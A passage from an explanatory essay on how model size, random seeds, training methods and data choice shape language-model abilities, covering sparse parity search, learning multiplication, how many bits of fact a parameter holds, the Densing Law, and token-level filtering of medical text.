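Whether one larger run takes less computation than several smaller ones depends on how quickly p, the chance of success, rises with size. With the same training data, computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If Pythia models with 14 million parameters learned to copy 30 percent of the time, an engineer would need nine runs for 95 percent confidence of at least one success. Those nine runs would take 126 units of computation, against 160 for one run with 160 million parameters. If the 31-million-parameter models had that 30 percent chance instead, nine runs would take 279 units, more than the single larger run. Both comparisons assume that the larger network always succeeds. If its true chance were only 74 percent, ten successes in ten runs would still happen one time in twenty,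 and the engineer would need three runs for 95 percent confidence.

The engineer can also stop runs early and do more of them. Suppose an ability appears in 15 percent of runs after a quarter of the usual training and in 30 percent by the end. Nineteen short runs give a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and they take less training than five full runs. Reaching the same chance with full runs takes nine. But if only 2 percent succeed after a quarter of the training, the short runs take about four times as much training as the full ones. Poli and Yilmaz tested 11 kinds of model on five classification datasets. A single run took the least training for modest accuracy targets, but many short restarts took less for targets near the best accuracy a model could reach. These were small classifiers, so the result may not hold for language models.

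Restarting also requires the engineer to know roughly how likely a run is to succeed, and estimating that reliably takes many runs. If the network is below the minimum size, the chance of success is zero and restarting will not help. On four of the harder tests that van der Wal and colleagues used, Pythia models of every size up to 410 million parameters did no better than guessing.

Restarting training is a poor substitute for scale when one network must have many abilities. Suppose a developer wants five, each with an independent 30 percent chance of appearing in a run. All five will appear in 0.24 percent of runs, so the developer would need 1,232 runs for a 95 percent chance of at least one run with all five. If a larger network had a 95 percent chance of gaining each ability, it would gain all five 77 percent of the time, and three runs would be enough. Real abilities share components,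 so their chances are probably not independent, and 1,232 is likely too high. Still, a larger network can raise the chances of many abilities at once, including ones nobody thought to test. An engineer who wants one narrow ability benefits much less from this, and may do better by trying again with a small network.

### Chance in larger models

The average scores of larger models vary little between seeds. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting weights. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the scores averaged 70 percent with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On GSM8K they averaged 4.1 percent with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, which is larger relative to the average.

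These steady averages don't rule out luck in particular abilities, since each test mixes many skills. In the Pythia runs, van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was usually stable across seeds, with two outliers, both at 410 million parameters. Yet on individual questions, models that differed only in their seeds agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

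Small differences in training can also change conclusions about a specific skill. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines whether a short first stage of training on artificial data helps. Three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model had average test scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, but the measured effect of the first stage on a grammar test ranged across seeds from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. The researchers could run most of their other set-ups only once.

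When an ability is out of reach, every seed fails. Madaan and colleagues found that all ten of their models scored close to chance on MMLU when they had to answer with a letter, but averaged 37 percent when they chose between the texts of the answers. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture suddenly improved at answering with letters after about 800 billion tokens. This was a single run, so we can't tell whether the timing would change with the seed.

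Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found something similar in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Changing only the random seed could shift test accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, as much as the improvements researchers often report for a new architecture. But no model could solve even a simple two-step problem, such as working out a person's birth year from a statement that they were born in the same year as someone else. Allen-Zhu attributes much of the unpredictability to gaps in the training data. A model that sees one-step and three-step problems but no two-step problems may learn the three-step ones in some runs and not in others.

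None of these groups repeated a training run on a model with more than 7 billion parameters, and the abilities that most clearly appeared with some seeds and not others were simple ones in much smaller networks. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. If they do, the most capable models should gain simple abilities such as copying almost every time, and chance would matter most for abilities that a model of that size can only just learn. A developer who trained one such model and found an ability missing would not know whether the model was too small or the run was unlucky, and could not afford nine runs to find out.

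## How a larger network finds a rare pattern, and how knowing the pattern replaces size

In the Pythia runs, larger models learned to copy a string more reliably than smaller ones, and the ability appeared once their attention heads attended to the right positions. Size may therefore help partly because training searches more effectively in a larger network. If so, a small network could have the capacity for a solution that training never finds. Researchers test this idea on artificial problems whose solutions they already know.

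### Three switches out of fifty

A light bulb is connected to 50 switches, only three of which affect it. Flipping any one of those three always changes the bulb. A learner gets many random settings of the switches, each with the resulting state of the bulb, and must work out which three matter. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain the sparse parity problem. "Parity" refers to whether an odd or even number of the three switches are on, which determines the bulb's state. Michaud and colleagues' artificial tasks were problems of this kind.

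There are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible sets of three. A wrong set predicts the bulb correctly half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 25 examples, the chance that any wrong set remains is less than one in a thousand, and a simple program could check all 19,600 almost instantly. The rule also takes little storage, since a network with three neurons can represent it.

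A partly right guess scores no better than a completely wrong one. Suppose switches 1, 2 and 3 matter and the learner guesses 1, 2 and 4. The guess fails whenever switches 3 and 4 are in different positions, which is half the time. A guess with all three switches wrong also fails half the time. Gradient descent works by small improvements, and here no wrong set of three is better than another.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) shows that a faint signal remains because a neuron can respond to many switches at once. For example, a neuron might weigh all 50 switches equally and be active when at least 29 are on. If each switch is +1 or −1 and the bulb is the product of the three relevant switches, the slope for each weight depends on the average of bulb × switch, which counts as zero whenever the neuron is inactive.

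- For a relevant switch, bulb × switch equals the product of the other two relevant switches. When most switches are on, any two of them match slightly more often than not, so the average comes to about 0.005.
- For an irrelevant switch, the product involves four different switches, and the average is about −0.0002.

An average over 100 examples typically misses its true value by about 0.04, eight times the larger of these signals. Reducing the noise to the size of that signal would take about 6,600 examples, although 25 examples contain the answer.

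The signal grows as training proceeds. Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network that multiplies three sums. Each sum covers its own group of switches, only one of which is relevant. The slope for each relevant weight is the product of the other two, so if all three equal w, each grows at a rate of w². A weight then takes half a unit of time to grow from 1 to 2, a quarter to grow from 2 to 4, and an eighth to grow from 4 to 8. The error stays near 50 percent until the relevant weights outweigh the irrelevant ones, and then it drops sharply.

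Ordinary networks behaved similarly. Their loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply, but the relevant weights had been growing all along. None of a million runs of one set-up succeeded unusually early, though some would have if training were random guessing.

### The limit on learning from averages

Gradient descent learns from noisy averages over examples. Theorists have proved that any learner that works this way needs a number of averages that grows at least roughly as n^k, where n is the number of switches and k is the number that matter. Such a learner cannot do much better than trying every possible set of k switches. Going from 50 switches to 100 multiplies the number of sets by about 8 if three switches matter, and by about 75 if six do.

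Edelman and colleagues state the bound in a form that involves scale directly. Leaving out logarithmic factors, for at least one of the possible sets,

chance of success ≤ 2 × parameters × steps × examples / number of possible sets

where "examples" means the number behind each estimate of the slopes. For three switches out of 50, the bound is easy to meet. With six relevant switches out of 1,000, there are about 1.4 quadrillion possible sets. A network with a million parameters, trained for 1,000 steps on 10,000 examples, would then have less than a 1.5 percent chance. An engineer can raise that limit with a larger network, more steps or more data, in other words with scale.

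The bound applies to the learning method. If the examples contain no errors, solving simultaneous equations finds the relevant switches quickly, even among thousands. If the bulb sometimes gives a wrong reading at random, researchers believe no method is quick.

### What extra width buys

The two groups seem to disagree about how a wider network, one with more neurons side by side, gets past this obstacle. Barak and colleagues trained networks with between one and 3 million neurons to find three relevant switches out of 30, 40 or 50, with 1,000 runs at each setting. Training time levelled off as the networks grew. If each neuron had been searching at random on its own, a thousand times as many neurons would have finished about a thousand times sooner. The main benefit of width was that fewer runs took extremely long.

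Edelman and colleagues carried out about 200,000 training runs, with up to 300 switches, up to 100,000 neurons and datasets of 100 to a million examples. Extra width made success more likely, reduced the number of examples needed, and shortened training. They describe width as a parallel search for lucky neurons, whose random starting weights already favour the right switches.

Their proof uses neurons that each start out connected to only a few random switches, though training can later change every connection. A neuron with fewer starting connections is less likely to cover all the relevant switches. If it does cover them, it receives less noise, and the number of examples it needs shrinks roughly in proportion to s^(k−1), where s is the number of starting connections and k is the number of relevant switches. The table applies this to three relevant switches out of 50, but only as an illustration,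 because the proof covers only even values of k.

| Switches each neuron starts with | Chance that a neuron covers all three | Neurons for a 95% chance that at least one does | Examples needed, relative to the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 5.8% | 50 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 488 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 5,871 | 1% |

The third column uses the same formula as repeated training runs, except that here all the attempts take place inside one network.

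The two papers share five authors, and their results are consistent. In the 2022 experiments, the networks received fresh random examples at every step, so an ordinary neuron eventually picked up the signal, and more neurons only repeated the same gradual process. In the 2023 experiments, the networks reused a fixed set of examples, often too few for an ordinary neuron, so it mattered whether the network contained one with lucky starting weights. In both sets of experiments, a small network could succeed if it had enough data, and width protected against unlucky starting weights.

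A language model trains on a vast amount of text, but any one rare skill may appear in only a little of it, so the fixed-dataset experiments are probably the closer comparison for such a skill. If so, a larger model would have an advantage in learning it. Edelman and colleagues also tried wide networks on 16 ordinary spreadsheet-style datasets. Width usually improved accuracy there too, though they call these results preliminary.

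*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) gives a formula for the trade-off between width and data. For sparse parity, the number of examples times the number of different neurons must reach roughly n^(k−1), so ten times as many different neurons would cut the examples needed by about a factor of ten. Near-copies of the same neuron hardly count, so a very wide network gains little from its size if its neurons all respond alike. Once we know which k switches matter, about k neurons are enough, however many switches there are. The theory covers two-layer networks and an idealised form of training, and ordinary training can do worse than it predicts.

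### Attention heads as searchers

A transformer has to find the relevant positions with its attention heads. Baherwani and colleagues built a task that isolates this search, which they call the linear map task. The network reads 16 random bits and must output another 16, each the parity of three input bits. Those three bits depend on the output position and stay the same throughout training. Every output is therefore a small sparse parity problem with 560 possible sets of three input bits.

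During training, the loss of a transformer with one layer and eight attention heads stayed flat for long stretches, then fell suddenly each time the network learned one of the outputs. At one drop examined closely, two heads changed from attending almost evenly to all the bits to attending to the right ones. Networks with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times.

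Baherwani and colleagues then varied the total number of input bits and how many of them mattered. With 8 bits, the network could learn any version of the task. With 16, it struggled most when about half the bits mattered. With 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one bit or on all of them. The difficulty roughly follows the number of possible sets of relevant bits, which is largest when half the bits matter. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits from 16, and about 601 million ways to choose 16 from 32.

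A longer input can make even a simple pattern hard to find. In a second task, a fixed rule generated each row of coloured cells from the row above, and each new cell depended on only three neighbouring cells. The network had to infer from the earlier rows which of 256 possible rules applied. The right attention pattern was the same for every rule, yet the initial plateau in training grew with the length of the rows, and with rows of 512 cells no network made any progress in 10,000 steps.

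#### Which kind of size helps

Adding parameters helped only in the right part of the network. More attention heads lowered the loss on both tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for the pattern. With the total width fixed at 128, even 128 heads of the smallest possible size could learn the linear map task. Such heads learned much more slowly on the coloured cells, probably because each one also had to carry information about the rule.

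A one-layer network reliably solved the linear map task, while networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve it within 10,000 steps. But deeper networks did better on the coloured cells with many rules. An engineer who scaled up every part of the network together would not learn which part had helped.

Changing the architecture could matter more than changing the size. MLP-Mixer replaces attention with a learned table of how much each position should draw on every other, and it uses the same table for every input. It learned the linear map task about ten times faster than a transformer, and when the input grew to 32 bits, it was the only architecture tested that still made progress. But it did worse than a transformer on the coloured cells, where it had to learn the same three-cell pattern separately for every position.

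#### Supplying the pattern

In the most informative experiment, Baherwani and colleagues pointed the network to the correct positions by adding a constant to their attention scores before each head turned its scores into weights. They left the size of the network and the training data unchanged. With 8 relevant bits out of 16, the ordinary network had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps, while the network with the added constant learned the task in under 1,000. On the coloured cells, the constant shortened the flat stretch to about 100 steps for every row length, including 512 cells, where every network had previously failed.

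The network still had to learn to calculate the parity, so that must have been easy compared with finding the right positions. On these tasks, size had mattered mainly for that search. Baherwani and colleagues note that the right positions here were fixed in advance, whereas for an ability like induction they depend on the text, and such patterns may behave differently.

### Multiplication: a test of whether size is enough

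In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, with two layers and four attention heads, to multiply two four-digit numbers. After 80,800 question-and-answer examples, it got about 81 percent of the digits right but only about 1 percent of whole answers. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

The networks wrote their answers from the units digit upwards. They quickly learned the first two digits and the last one, and later the third, but never the four in between. Working through 2,345 × 6,789 = 15,920,205 by hand shows why the middle digits are harder.

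| Digit, from the right | Products to add | Carry | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 45 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| 2nd | 40 + 36 | 4 | 80 | 0 |
| 3rd | 35 + 32 + 27 | 8 | 102 | 2 |
| 4th | 30 + 28 + 24 + 18 | 10 | 110 | 0 |
| 5th | 24 + 21 + 16 | 11 | 72 | 2 |
| 6th | 18 + 14 | 7 | 39 | 9 |
| 7th | 12 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| 8th | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth digit depends on ten products, including those that contribute to the carry. If the network leaves out even one, the digit is usually wrong, so a method that is mostly right may earn little reward, as with the switches. Bai and colleagues conclude that training settles into a state where the network never learns to combine information from so many places.

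They found two changes that fixed this in the same two-layer network. First, they included the worked steps of the multiplication in the training examples, then removed a few on each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. The network then got every test answer right without writing any steps. Second, they used no worked steps but added a loss term that rewarded the network for representing the running sum at each digit. With this term, the network got 99 percent of answers right.

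Two networks of the same size had very different abilities because they were trained differently, which comes close to directly refuting the strong form of the claim about scale. The successful training procedures also gave the network extra information about each example, so the data were not strictly the same.

The evidence that size doesn't help is weaker. Bai and colleagues tried only one larger network, and they cite an earlier result in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95 percent accuracy after further training on multiplication, evidently largely because of its size and pretraining.

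A larger network also does not necessarily learn arithmetic the way people do it. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) compares addition in transformers with 10 million, 20 million and 100 million parameters and in a pretrained model of about a billion. None of them learned the digits in the order the schoolbook method would suggest.

### How far a known solution can replace scale

When people know a complete method, they can build it into a small network. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a public contest to make the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. In an early attempt, two AI coding tools trained networks of 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. By spring 2026, the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters, and the smallest with weights set by hand had 10. In October, *Infinity Machine* (2026) reported a design with 5 parameters, which an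 AI agent produced in eight minutes for $1.05.

GPT-3, by comparison, needed 175 billion parameters to get most three-digit sums right. This favors the small networks, because GPT-3 learned a great deal else and nobody trained it specifically to add. The contest also doesn't count fixed codes that mark each digit's position, and it counts a parameter only once if the network uses it in several places. So part of the method is built into the network's design rather than its parameters.

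The contest shows the difference between what a network can represent and what training can find. Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, trained a network with 57 parameters from random weights and calls the difference in size between it and hand-built networks the "discoverability gap". Knowledge of the problem helped close this gap. Sums with long chains of carries are rare among random numbers, so Zarechnev put many more of them into the early training data. With this change, all three seeds succeeded on a slightly larger network, up from about one in ten.

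An engineer can also remove the search by changing how the problem is laid out. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arranged the products of the two numbers' binary digits in a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involved only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for one step in 15 seconds and applied it repeatedly. It trained on numbers of up to 6 binary digits and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. A transformer with 6,625 parameters learned the single step equally well on the same grid, but its errors built up when it repeated the step on larger grids.

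Wei takes this as evidence that multiplication was never hard, and that the usual way of presenting it created the difficulty. But Wei had to know long multiplication to use this method, because a program that already followed the correct rule supplied the layout and the right answer for every step.

Worked steps can also make parity itself learnable. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity rule from examples that show the intermediate results. As the researchers gradually remove those results, the network learns to calculate the answer directly, which it could not feasibly have learned from questions and answers alone. In related experiments on tasks such as keeping a running remainder, however, networks became less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of input as more steps were removed.

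*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) avoids the need for worked steps by training the network in stages. Each stage adds one bit to the parity learned in the previous stage. The engineer must still know that the problem can be broken down this way.

All these methods need someone to know the intermediate steps, the relevant positions or a good layout, which severely restricts their use in language models. Baherwani and colleagues point out that ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so an engineer has no target pattern to bias the heads towards. In the Pythia experiments, they copied the patterns from a version of the model that already had the ability. Bai and colleagues chose the running sum because long multiplication is well known, and they had first studied a network that could do it. Nobody has a comparable list of steps for finding a security flaw in an unfamiliar program.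 When people can write down a complete method, as they can for multiplication, a language model can usually call a calculator or a short program instead.

People can often solve individual cases of a problem, and write out each solution, without being able to state a general method. These worked examples give a network part of what a known method would, but it may need many of them. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), transformers learned multiplication quickly when every training example showed the steps. With seven-digit numbers and steps in only a tenth of the examples, training failed with all three random seeds, even though every worked example was correct.

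## Facts need parameters, and procedures need far fewer

The AdderBoard networks can be tiny because one short method works for all 10^20 possible pairs of 10-digit numbers. No method produces the year a particular bridge opened, and knowing when a thousand other bridges opened barely narrows it down. A network has to store that year in its weights or guess, and better training can't change this because facts of this kind have no compact solution.

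### How much a parameter can hold

Information theory measures storage in bits, and n bits are enough to pick one of 2^n equally likely options. If a founding year could be any of about 500 years, storing it takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits.

In earlier work with Yuanzhi Li, Allen-Zhu measured how many bits of fact a transformer can store. They invented up to 20 million people with random details such as birth dates, universities and employers, turned these details into short biographies, and trained networks only on those biographies. Because they had drawn the details at random, they knew how much information the biographies contained. For example, a birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes 16 bits, and a university drawn from 300 takes 8. They used each network's accuracy to calculate the fewest bits it must have stored. This came to about 2 bits per parameter for networks of many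 sizes and shapes, provided each fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues got a higher figure by training networks on random strings. These strings contain no pattern, so a network that predicts them better than chance must have memorised them. The total memorised grew with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

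The two experiments measure different things. Morris and colleagues count any improvement in predicting the training strings, while the biography networks had to connect a person with a detail across many differently worded sentences. The lower figure is probably the better estimate of a model's capacity for facts it can use.

A billion facts of 9 bits each would total 9 billion bits. Storing them would take 2.5 billion parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 4.5 billion at 2 bits. That covers only the years. The model also has to store which bridge or museum each year belongs to, and it needs room for grammar and everything else it does.

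A model needs to be large to know a billion facts at once, but not to know any one of them. By the same arithmetic, one founding year takes three to five parameters' worth of storage, and an engineer can probably get even a small network to learn it by repeating it often enough in the training text.

Language models train on far more text than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one part in 2,000 of that text. In their experiments on real text, networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then kept less about each passage as they learned more general patterns.

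### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If facts need a minimum amount of storage, a test of obscure facts should show roughly how large a model is, even when its developer keeps the size secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes such a test, with 1,400 questions on facts such as the founding years of universities and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li left out questions whose answers a model could calculate.

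The questions fall into seven tiers of 200, based on which of six models answered them correctly. The models range in size from half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question is in the third tier, for instance, if a model with 32 billion parameters answered it correctly and one with 7.6 billion did not. None of the six could answer the questions in the last tier. A model's score is its share of right answers, averaged across the tiers.

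Li then tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to a model's score, and size accounted for 91 percent of the variation in scores. The test's design contributes to this pattern, because Li had sorted the questions by the size of model that could answer them. But the design did not force models from 19 developers, with different data and methods, to all fall close to one line.

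The estimates for individual models are rough. The 90 percent range extends about threefold in either direction, so Li's estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Refusals also lower the estimates, because the scoring counts them as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the fifth-tier questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15 percent. Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 percent overall, down from 72.6 percent for 3.7 Sonnet, a drop that would normally indicate a model more than 20 times smaller. Li therefore treats the figures for cautious models as lower bounds.

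An earlier version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. In a LessWrong post, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), Sturb and LawrenceC showed that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, although the paper said it did not, and that about 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper and code in about four days, without any review, and later changed the scoring and removed 89 questions. Because the estimate changed so much, the method can give at best the order of magnitude of a closed model's parameter count.

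Facts seem to need stored parameters but little computation. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but their total number of parameters predicted Li's scores better than the number used per token. In Allen-Zhu's biography experiments, networks that used 8.8 percent of their parameters at a time stored only about 1.3 times less than ordinary networks of the same total size.

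### Why rare facts need a larger model

A fact that appears often in the training text changes the weights many times, and learning it noticeably lowers the average loss. A fact that appears only a few times in a trillion tokens changes the weights only a few times, and the network has to fit it into limited storage alongside more common facts. In the biography experiments, networks that saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000 stored only about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the amount of useful knowledge they stored fell a further twentyfold at 100 appearances, but only 1.3-fold at 1,000.

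How often a fact appears matters more than how famous its subject is. Li found that for places and institutions with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73 percent of the time and the right founding or opening year 47 percent of the time. For those with pages in five or fewer, the figures were 30 and 26 percent. People often mention a famous bridge but rarely say when it opened. Models also knew the founding years of journals much better than those of towns with similar coverage. Li attributes this to reference lists, which repeat journals' names and dates many times, while a town's founding date often appears only in the history section of its own page.

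The frequency of facts in text falls off roughly as a power law, so a model with room for ten times as many facts can store facts about ten times rarer. This would explain why each tenfold increase in size raises scores by a similar number of points on a test whose questions range evenly from common to obscure.

### The Densing Law

Another well-known trend makes size seem less and less important. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, compared models with a reference family. To estimate how test scores rise with size in that family, they trained six small networks, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on the same text and combined the results with those of larger models from the family. A model's capability density is the number of parameters the reference family would need for the same score, divided by the number the model actually has. If a model with 4 billion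 parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion would, its density is 3.

Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, and the best models of 2024 reached about 3. Xiao and colleagues fitted a trend line to the highest densities over time and found that they doubled about every 3.3 months. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about elevenfold in a year.

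This evidence is limited because only one of the five tests behind it, MMLU, depends heavily on facts. The others are a set of logic puzzles, competition mathematics and two collections of short programming problems. The law also covers only parameter count, not the other parts of scale. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to more and better training data, such as the 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3 against 1.4 trillion for the first Llama. So many of the smaller models matched larger ones after training on much more text, as Chinchilla did, and they don't refute the strong form of the claim either. Xiao and colleagues also warn that test questions in the training data may have inflated some scores.

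Li checked whether factual knowledge follows the same trend, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If it did, the score of a model of fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. Li measured a gain of 0.13 points, with a 95 percent range from −0.04 to 0.33, and so could not detect an improvement. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated an earlier version of this analysis in several ways, such as allowing for differences between developers, and got the same result each time. They add that Li's finding applies only to rare facts, which the Densing Law was not meant to cover. The two results are compatible if developers have learned to fit procedures, but not facts, into fewer parameters.

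### Looking facts up

A model that can consult a database or run a program doesn't need to store everything it uses. *T1* (2025) proves that a model that can call a tool to test whether a + b = c need not memorise any of the table of sums. Comparing the tool with a memorised table overstates its advantage, since the AdderBoard networks add without storing a table either. Facts have no such shortcut, so storing them outside the model does save parameters. A billion 9-bit values fit on about 1.1 gigabytes of disk, and anyone can add or correct one without retraining the model.

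Small models need this help most. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026), for example, reports a model that rivals much larger ones on reasoning but clearly trails them on tests of broad knowledge. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026), Lee, Kang and colleagues sampled several continuations from points partway through small models' solutions, and classed a point as a knowledge bottleneck if none reached the right answer. These bottlenecks were much more common in science problems than in mathematics.

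At such points, prompting the models to double-check themselves helped only a little, and a hint from an unrelated problem did almost nothing. A relevant hint that did not reveal the answer helped far more. This is good evidence that the models lacked something that more thinking could not supply, though a hint may contain a useful reasoning step as well as a fact.

Lee and colleagues then trained a model with 4 billion parameters to query stronger models, which saw the queries but not the original problem. Before this training, the small model solved 21 percent of 1,158 hard problems at least once in eight tries. Afterward it solved 46 percent, compared with 42 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model of the same family. But in the earlier experiments, larger models generally made better use of the same hints. Looking things up can make up for much of what a small model fails to store, but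 the model still has to identify what it lacks, query for it and use the answer in its reasoning.

### Abilities that fit neither class

Li compared several tests on how closely their scores follow model size and how much those scores rise each month for models of a fixed size.

| Test | What it contains | Variation explained by size | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | Obscure facts | 91% | about 0.1 points |
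| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 90% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 71% | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 69% | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 52% | 1.99 points |

The exact figures for the last four tests are uncertain because they come from scores that developers published, for 10 models on SimpleQA and 25 to 30 on the others. The order still shows that not every ability is purely stored knowledge or purely a procedure, since the two versions of MMLU fall in between. Answering an exam question in law or medicine takes facts and also some reasoning about which of them apply.

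Many of the abilities people care about combine facts and procedures. Someone looking for a security flaw has to trace what a program does, step by step, and also know how particular libraries behave unexpectedly. Translation requires a general grasp of grammar and knowledge of tens of thousands of words and idioms. The facts set a minimum size for the model, and getting the procedure to work within that size depends on training.

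Even recalling a fact is partly a procedure. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts. The study counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. For example, a model that knows where Oasis played its first show should also be able to say which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

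Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85 percent of the facts with 1 billion parameters and 23 percent with 27 billion, as the capacity estimates would suggest. The most capable models, such as GPT-5, stored 95 to 98 percent but could not directly recall a quarter to a third of all the facts. When these models could reason before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not directly recall, and far fewer of those they had not stored. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5 percent from the most-read ones, but directly recalled only 63 percent of the stored rare facts, compared with 85 percent of the popular ones. All the facts came from Wikipedia, so models probably store much less of what appears only in more obscure places.

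Some wrong answers that look like a lack of capacity are therefore failures to elicit what the model has stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps with questions that need no reasoning. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and its accuracy on SimpleQA still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent, so the extra computation alone helped. Real reasoning did better, largely because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer. When those facts were wrong, the final answer was also more likely to be wrong.

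## Steering abilities through the choice of training data

A network can't store the year a bridge opened unless that year appears in its training text. Engineers choose that text, which gives them their most direct control over what a model can do. They can add medical pages if they want a model to know medicine, or remove them if they don't, whereas no step size or number of layers corresponds to medicine or French.

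Choosing training data still gives engineers loose control over a network's abilities. They choose documents, but the network learns from every token in them. Its abilities also depend on how often a pattern recurs, which other patterns compete with it, and when in training it appears.

### French learned from English pages

GPT-2 picked up some French although its developers had filtered non-English pages out of its training text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes how they built that text, about 40 gigabytes, from some 8 million web pages linked in well-rated posts on the forum Reddit. About 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000, remained in fragments inside English pages. One writer quoted a French phrase and translated it in brackets, and another page gave the French for "perfume". These fragments were enough for the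 model to show some basic French when its prompt contained example pairs of English and French sentences.

The page filter worked, but it classified whole pages. Researchers can also estimate the effect of much smaller pieces of text with influence functions, which approximate how a model's output would change if one piece of training data had counted slightly more. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites work by Grosse and colleagues from 2023 that did this for single tokens and found that their influence varied substantially within a document. Some text also strengthens an ability without being about the subject, so a document's topic is only a rough guide to what a network will learn from it.

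### Removing medicine

Rathi and Radford tested how well engineers can keep a model from learning an ability by deleting the text that teaches it from the training data. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. They had to decide for themselves what counted as medicine, and they included diagnoses, drugs and virology but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy.

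To find the medical text, the researchers began with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They labelled a token as medical if at least two medical features responded strongly to it, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count and not just "catheter". They used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier that needed much less compute and could therefore process the whole pretraining text.

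They then compared two ways of filtering. A document filter drops every document that a classifier marks as medical. A token filter keeps the document but stops the network from training on its medical tokens. A stricter version of the token filter, called removal, also replaces those tokens with a blank marker. The classifier marked 18 percent of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23 percent of all documents contained no medical tokens. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still lets scattered medical phrases through, much as GPT-2's page filter let French through.

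Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered text. Token filtering did less harm to the models' ability in biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. They report that token removal slowed the learning of medicine more than 7,000-fold at the largest size, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering.

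#### What a slowdown of 7,000 means

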